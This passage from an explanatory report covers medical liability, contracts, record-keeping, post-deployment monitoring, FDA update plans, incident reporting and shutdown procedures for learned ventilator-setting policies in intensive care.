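Making it easier to sue the maker would relieve clinicians more directly, and the EU directive partly does this. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the maker disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, such as a requirement to keep a log.

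The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of complexity, so a ventilator policy would probably qualify. The maker can rebut each presumption.

These rules help most when the software is opaque but the harm is clear, and less when a policy chooses slightly worse settings than a good doctor would. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and a 22% chance that a setting caused a death may not count as likely.

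The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October, in its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

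The withdrawal matters most when the software isn't defective but someone used it carelessly, for example when a hospital used a policy on children that the maker had tested only on adults. An injured child's family would have to rely on national negligence law, which differs between countries. The proposal may return in some form. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October, while the center-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

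### When the ventilator acts without asking

In the fifth case, a supervised closed loop acts on the false 86% and keeps raising PEEP while the patient's blood pressure falls.

No clinician approved these changes, but a court could still examine the decisions clinicians made. A doctor chose automatic control for a patient who was short of fluid and set the upper limit on PEEP. If that limit was 20 cm H2O when a careful doctor would have chosen 12, the doctor may be negligent. A nurse who ignored the blood pressure alarm may be negligent too. The hospital would usually pay any damages for both, and it might be at fault itself if one nurse had to watch too many automated ventilators.

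The maker is the most obvious defendant, because its controller treated a weak signal as a true reading. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2025 review, describes a simple rule that makes the developer liable for an autonomous tool used correctly and the clinician liable for a tool that only assists. The rule doesn't fit a supervised closed loop well, because the device acts on its own while a clinician remains nominally in charge.

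Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact, yet they think the driver would probably be liable in the UK. A ventilator could similarly sound an alarm and hand over to a nurse only after the patient's blood pressure had collapsed. A court should ask whether the nurse had enough time to act, not only whether the manual made the nurse responsible.

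An injured patient in the United States could be unable to win a lawsuit against anyone. If the device had premarket approval and worked as approved, federal law might block a claim about its design. If the staff set sensible limits and responded promptly, they weren't negligent. A hospital should therefore be reluctant to give software this much authority unless the maker agrees by contract to pay for injuries the controller causes.

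In the EU, the patient could claim compensation from the maker without showing that anyone was careless. If one company makes the ventilator and another makes the policy, both may be liable for the full amount, provided the ventilator company built in the policy or agreed to the connection. Merely providing a port that other companies' software can use doesn't count as agreement.

### What a hospital can settle beforehand

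A hospital should name one senior clinician as the owner of the system, with the authority to switch it off. The owner keeps the validation evidence, approves the limits on its recommendations, and makes sure someone reads the reports of bad advice. This helps the hospital show the kind of care Price calls for. The owner shouldn't become a second liability sink, so the hospital's board should approve the decision to use the system and accept responsibility for it in writing.

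The contract should state who pays for each kind of failure. The maker could agree to cover claims caused by faulty software or undisclosed limits, while the hospital covers those caused by poor training or use outside the intended purpose. The hospital should refuse any clause that stops its clinicians from seeking a contribution from the maker. It should also ask for proof of insurance, because a single brain injury claim could bankrupt a small company and leave it unable to pay what it promised. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what the maker owes an injured patient, but the companies and the hospital can still agree on how to divide the cost.

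A European hospital can also count as a manufacturer. The directive includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and it can apply to products made for publicly funded services. A hospital that trained its own ventilator policy would therefore probably be liable for defects even if it was not at fault. The same could be true if it bought a policy and substantially retrained it without the original manufacturer's agreement, so the contract should say who may change the software.

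For each recommendation, the system should automatically store what the software received, what the clinician saw and what happened next. For the patient with cold hands, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Software | Policy version 2.3, PEEP limit 16 |
| Data received | Saturation 86% at 08:00, weak pulse signal, last blood gas at 03:10 |
| Clinician's own plan, before seeing the advice | Keep PEEP at 8 and check the sensor (08:02) |
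| Advice shown | Raise PEEP to 12, with a weak-signal warning (08:03) |
| Decision | Refused after moving the sensor to the ear, saturation 94% (08:06) |
| Ventilator setting afterward | PEEP 8 |

Recording the clinician's own plan first may help in court as well as at the bedside. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after. The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the extra reading didn't help the patient, but jurors may have taken it as a sign of care.

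Evidence about the software's mistakes can also help a defendant. In the Brown University experiment, when the AI had missed the bleeding too, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A hospital can't offer a comparable figure for a learned ventilator policy, because nobody knows how often its recommendations are wrong. It could report how often experts judged the policy's silent-mode advice unsafe, but it would have to explain that those judgments are opinions.

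A detailed record can also count against the clinician. It will show if a doctor confirmed a large PEEP change in two seconds or opened the advice an hour late. Some staff may dislike it for that reason, but it is still worth keeping. Without it, the patient can't find out what went wrong, and a doctor who did check the sensor can't prove it.

Patients should know about the software before anything goes wrong. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, a 2025 experiment, cites studies showing that patients want to know when AI is used in their care and to consent to it, but notes that there is not yet a standard way to tell them. The hospital would usually have to tell the family instead, on the first day if possible. As in a trial, staff could explain the clinician's role and the family's right to have the software switched off. If the system is closed-loop,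 they should say plainly that the ventilator changes some settings by itself.

If a patient is harmed, the family should hear what the software recommended, what the clinician did and what the hospital doesn't yet know. The hospital should keep the record and the exact version of the software, because a later update could make the recommendation impossible to reproduce. Staff should wait for an investigation before blaming the program, and the hospital shouldn't blame the doctor merely for being the last person to touch the ventilator.

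## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing a policy in use

A released policy stays the same until its maker updates it, but the hospital keeps changing. The unit may start admitting sicker patients or buy ventilators that measure pressure differently, and a new guideline may lead doctors to use more PEEP. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, so a policy that helped patients in its trial can harm later patients.

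Clinical prediction models have become less accurate over time. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration that produced more false alarms over time. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years of visits. Its performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining it twice a year raised the share of patient pairs it ranked correctly from 87.5% to 89.3%, and retraining four times a year did no better.

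Retraining a ventilator policy is riskier than retraining a model that predicts admissions, because ventilator records don't show which settings would have been right, whereas admission records show who was admitted. Once the policy is in use, new records also include care influenced by its own advice.

### How retraining can confirm an error

Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the records, but doctors at the bedside can tell that half of them are sicker. A PEEP of 12 instead of 8 lowers the death rate from 40% to 34% in the sicker half and from 20% to 18% in the other half. Before the policy's release, doctors choose 12 for 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others.

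| | Deaths at PEEP 8 | Deaths at PEEP 12 | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 120 of 500 (24.0%) | 154 of 500 (30.8%) | 274 |
| After release | 260 of 900 (28.9%) | 34 of 100 (34.0%) | 294 |

A policy trained on the first row recommends PEEP 8 for everyone because that setting has the lower death rate. Doctors follow the advice for all but 100 of the sicker patients, and 20 more patients die. But PEEP 8 still has the lower death rate in the second row, so when the maker retrains the policy on that row, it recommends PEEP 8 again.

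The usual checks would even look better. Agreement between doctors and the policy has risen from 50% to 90%, and the effective sample size has grown because more patients received the recommended setting. Conservative Q-learning would make the error harder to reverse because it lowers the estimated values of rare actions, and a PEEP of 12 has become rare.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision affects the outcome, which then becomes training data. In its example, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the team gives supportive care instead of life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Such a model can look accurate while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem.

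The maker should store the advice shown with every decision, so that anyone retraining the policy can tell which records it influenced. The bias would remain, because the records would still lack the doctors' reasons for choosing 12. Randomly assigning patients like these to 8 or 12 would remove it. Under random assignment, 30% would die at 8 and 26% at 12, and reliably detecting that difference would take about 2,000 patients at each setting. This would be another trial, with the same need for ethical approval and consent.

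### What to monitor and how soon a problem would show

The delays below are estimates for a hypothetical unit that has 12 patients on ventilators at a time, treats 600 a year, and receives 72 recommendations a day. A similar unit without the policy is the comparison group.

| Measure | Warning sign | Delay before it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Missing, old or impossible values, or a sudden change in the average | Hours to days |
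| Cases outside the training range | More patients with few similar cases in the training records | One to four weeks |
| Overrides by reason | Refusals double, or many cite the same fault | Days to two weeks |
| Settings outside protective limits | More hours above 8 ml/kg or a plateau pressure of 30 cmH2O | Two to eight weeks |
| Outcomes against the comparison group | More severe lack of oxygen, fewer ventilator-free days, more deaths | About 8 months, 14 months and 13 years, respectively |
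| Results by subgroup | Any of these signs in one group of patients | Ten times as long for a group that makes up a tenth of patients |

Staff find faults in input data quickly only if they check for them. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports a computer scientist's account of a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. Staff discovered the problem only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. A daily check of averages can catch some of these faults. For example, if a new analyzer reports oxygen in kilopascals instead of mmHg, a typical value drops from 75 to 10 overnight. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends also monitoring whether the software made its decisions at the right times.

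A change in the data doesn't always make a policy worse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. If more patients fall outside the training range, the hospital should first check whether the policy's advice for them is worse, and withhold that advice in the meantime.

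Override counts are more useful when clinicians give a reason. The hospital imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) lets clinicians mark whether they agree, why they are uncertain and whether the image was poor. A ventilator screen could offer "wrong reading", "low blood pressure", "patient's wishes" and "change too large", with the reason optional so that refusing takes no longer than accepting. A rise in refusals from 10% to 20% would be detectable after about 200 recommendations in each period. That many accumulate in less than three days, but a week or two is more realistic because many of them come from the same few patients and doctors.

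A falling override rate may mean that the advice has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it (automation bias). The simulations in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) examine how too much trust in a model can delay detecting its decline. A hospital should therefore have experts review a random sample of accepted recommendations. In an unsupervised closed loop, there may be no overrides to count. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests random expert checks for a similar problem in radiology, because staff report few of the harmful events that involve devices.

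To monitor protective limits, the hospital should count both the settings patients received and the recommendations that the software's bounds blocked. If the policy starts recommending large breaths, the number of blocked recommendations will rise even though no patient receives those breaths.

Outcomes under the policy should be compared with those of patients treated without it during the same period. A comparison with the year before the policy was introduced would mix its effect with other changes in care, a weakness that *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds in many studies. The comparison should also include every eligible patient. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) warns that clinicians may use an algorithm only for certain patients, such as the difficult ones. If they use it only for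 difficult patients, those patients will do worse than the rest even if the advice is good.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that good average results can hide harm to one group. Outcomes for small groups take a long time to measure, so it makes more sense to compare the treatment each group receives. At a German hospital, women received tidal volumes within the limit less often than men. The hospital could have found that gap long before it could have measured any effect on deaths.

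### Detecting two extra deaths per hundred patients

In the PEEP example, the policy raised the death rate from 27.4% to 29.4%. The number of patients needed to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise is

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.406 / 0.0004, or about 8,000 patients with the policy and 8,000 without. The invented unit would need 13 years, and by then the policy would have caused about 160 deaths. Twenty such units, with twenty more for comparison, would have enough patients in eight months. But they would also have had about 160 extra deaths, because pooling hospitals shortens the wait without reducing the number of patients needed.

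Hospitals can detect a large rise in the death rate sooner. A rise of 10 percentage points would take about 340 patients per group to detect, or seven months in one unit. Hospitals can also keep a running total of deaths above the expected number and investigate when it crosses a limit, without waiting for a fixed review date. A small rise will still take thousands of patients to detect.

A hospital should use early signs to decide when to pause a policy, because they appear much sooner than a difference in deaths, which it can't wait for. About 390 patients per group would be enough to detect a rise in the share with severe lack of oxygen from 16% to 24%. A change in treatment would show even sooner. In the example, the share of patients on a PEEP of 12 fell from half to a tenth, which the unit could detect after about 20 patients, in less than two weeks. This would give the unit a reason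 to ask whether its doctors agree with the change, though it wouldn't prove harm.

### What hospitals do now

Most American hospitals use AI, but many don't monitor it after introducing it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 41% used it to recommend treatments, though not necessarily through learned policies. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals with machine learning monitored it after introducing it. That year, 70.7% checked the accuracy of all or most of their models and 56.9% checked for bias, both up from 2023. However, the share that didn't know who had developed their models, and so couldn't report faults to the developer, rose from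 1.0% to 16.8%.

Hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" may mean only limited monitoring. The 21 experts whom Owens and colleagues interviewed described mostly improvised checks, and one health system had started with a single check a year. None described a well-funded, structured plan. Owens and colleagues suggest that a hospital can even benefit from ignorance, because it isn't always liable for harm it didn't know about. Manufacturers often lack monitoring plans too. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

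Hospitals have few tested methods for monitoring AI in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found only a small number of strong studies of live monitoring, and radiology was overrepresented among them. Before buying a ventilator policy, a hospital should therefore budget for staff to monitor it.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has approved the change in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides such a plan into a description of the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

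The December 2024 version of the guidance includes a hypothetical example of software that recommends ventilator settings for a clinician to enter. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition, using newly available data, and to adapt the model to individual hospitals. The maker needs no new submission if it follows the plan and the new version meets the preset limits on outcomes and adverse events. It does need one if it has to judge the new version against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, even though the plan covers the change itself.

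The entries below apply the FDA guidance to a learned ventilator policy. The last two are inferences.

| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Retraining on newer records of the same kind of patients | A plan can cover it |
| Receiving the same signals from a new ventilator model | A plan can cover it |
| Advising on children when the authorization covers only adults | New submission |
| Training with a new reward | New submission, unless the plan describes it |
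| Changing the ventilator directly instead of advising | New submission |

The plan should keep test patients separate from training patients and compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. The maker shouldn't release a version that fails its tests. The FDA also asks how the maker will monitor updates and whether it can return to an earlier version.

The hardest part of an update plan for a learned policy is choosing the test. If the maker tests the new version on records of care the policy has already influenced, the policy from the PEEP example could pass every time. The plan should require test data from randomized decisions, or at least from hospitals that don't use the policy.

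The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates. Healthcare Dive reported that as of November 2024 the agency had authorized change control plans but no device that adapts by itself. A ventilator policy shouldn't be the first such device, because it could change its advice before anyone had checked what it had learned.

### Reporting serious incidents

When a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, American hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer within the same period. The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. This deadline shortens to 5 working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. These rules cover medical devices, so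 they don't apply to software that qualifies for the decision-support exemption.

In the EU, the maker of a medical device must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. National rules determine what hospitals must report. *ReclAIm* (2025) notes that the AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. For medical devices, this duty won't apply before August 2028.

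Like lawsuits, incident reports work best for sudden harm. They would probably miss the harm from the policy in the PEEP example, because no single death would look unusual. EU law partly addresses this by requiring makers to report significant increases in less serious incidents or expected side effects if these could change the balance of benefit and risk. Reports should also include the software version because, as *From model failure to system harm* notes, records often don't link harmful events to particular updates.

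### Reducing authority and switching off

A hospital has options between keeping a policy and removing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal as responses, depending on the risk. For a ventilator policy, restriction can mean moving down the authority levels. If clinicians often reverse a closed-loop system's changes, the hospital could require confirmation for each change. If they then confirm too quickly to have checked the patient, the hospital could make the system advisory. If experts judge too much of the advice unsafe, it could return the policy to silent mode, which protects patients while the hospital looks for the cause. After a fault such as mixing up two patients' data, the hospital should move the policy straight to silent mode or turn it off.

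Any nurse or doctor at the bedside should be able to switch the policy off for their patient without giving a reason first. The senior clinician on duty should be able to switch it off for the whole unit, because the system's owner may be unreachable at night. Before anyone turns it back on, the owner should have a written explanation of the fault and results from silent mode that show the fault is gone. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a hospital that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers patients will have to stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities.

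After a policy is switched off, the ventilators keep running at their last settings, so someone has to check every patient whose settings the policy chose. If a closed-loop policy becomes advisory instead, the invented unit has 72 recommendations a day to review. At the 106 seconds per case that physicians took in the sepsis experiment, this adds about two hours of work a day. Going back to an earlier version may be easier, but it helps only if the update introduced the fault.

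Staff also need to know how to choose settings themselves, a skill they may lose if the policy usually does it. New doctors should learn to set PEEP before they use the policy, and experienced ones should regularly work shifts without it, in addition to having its recommendations hidden occasionally. The unit could also practice a full shutdown twice a year, with extra staff present. If the unit can't get through a shift safely without the policy, it has given the policy too much authority, because nobody will dare to switch the policy off when it fails.
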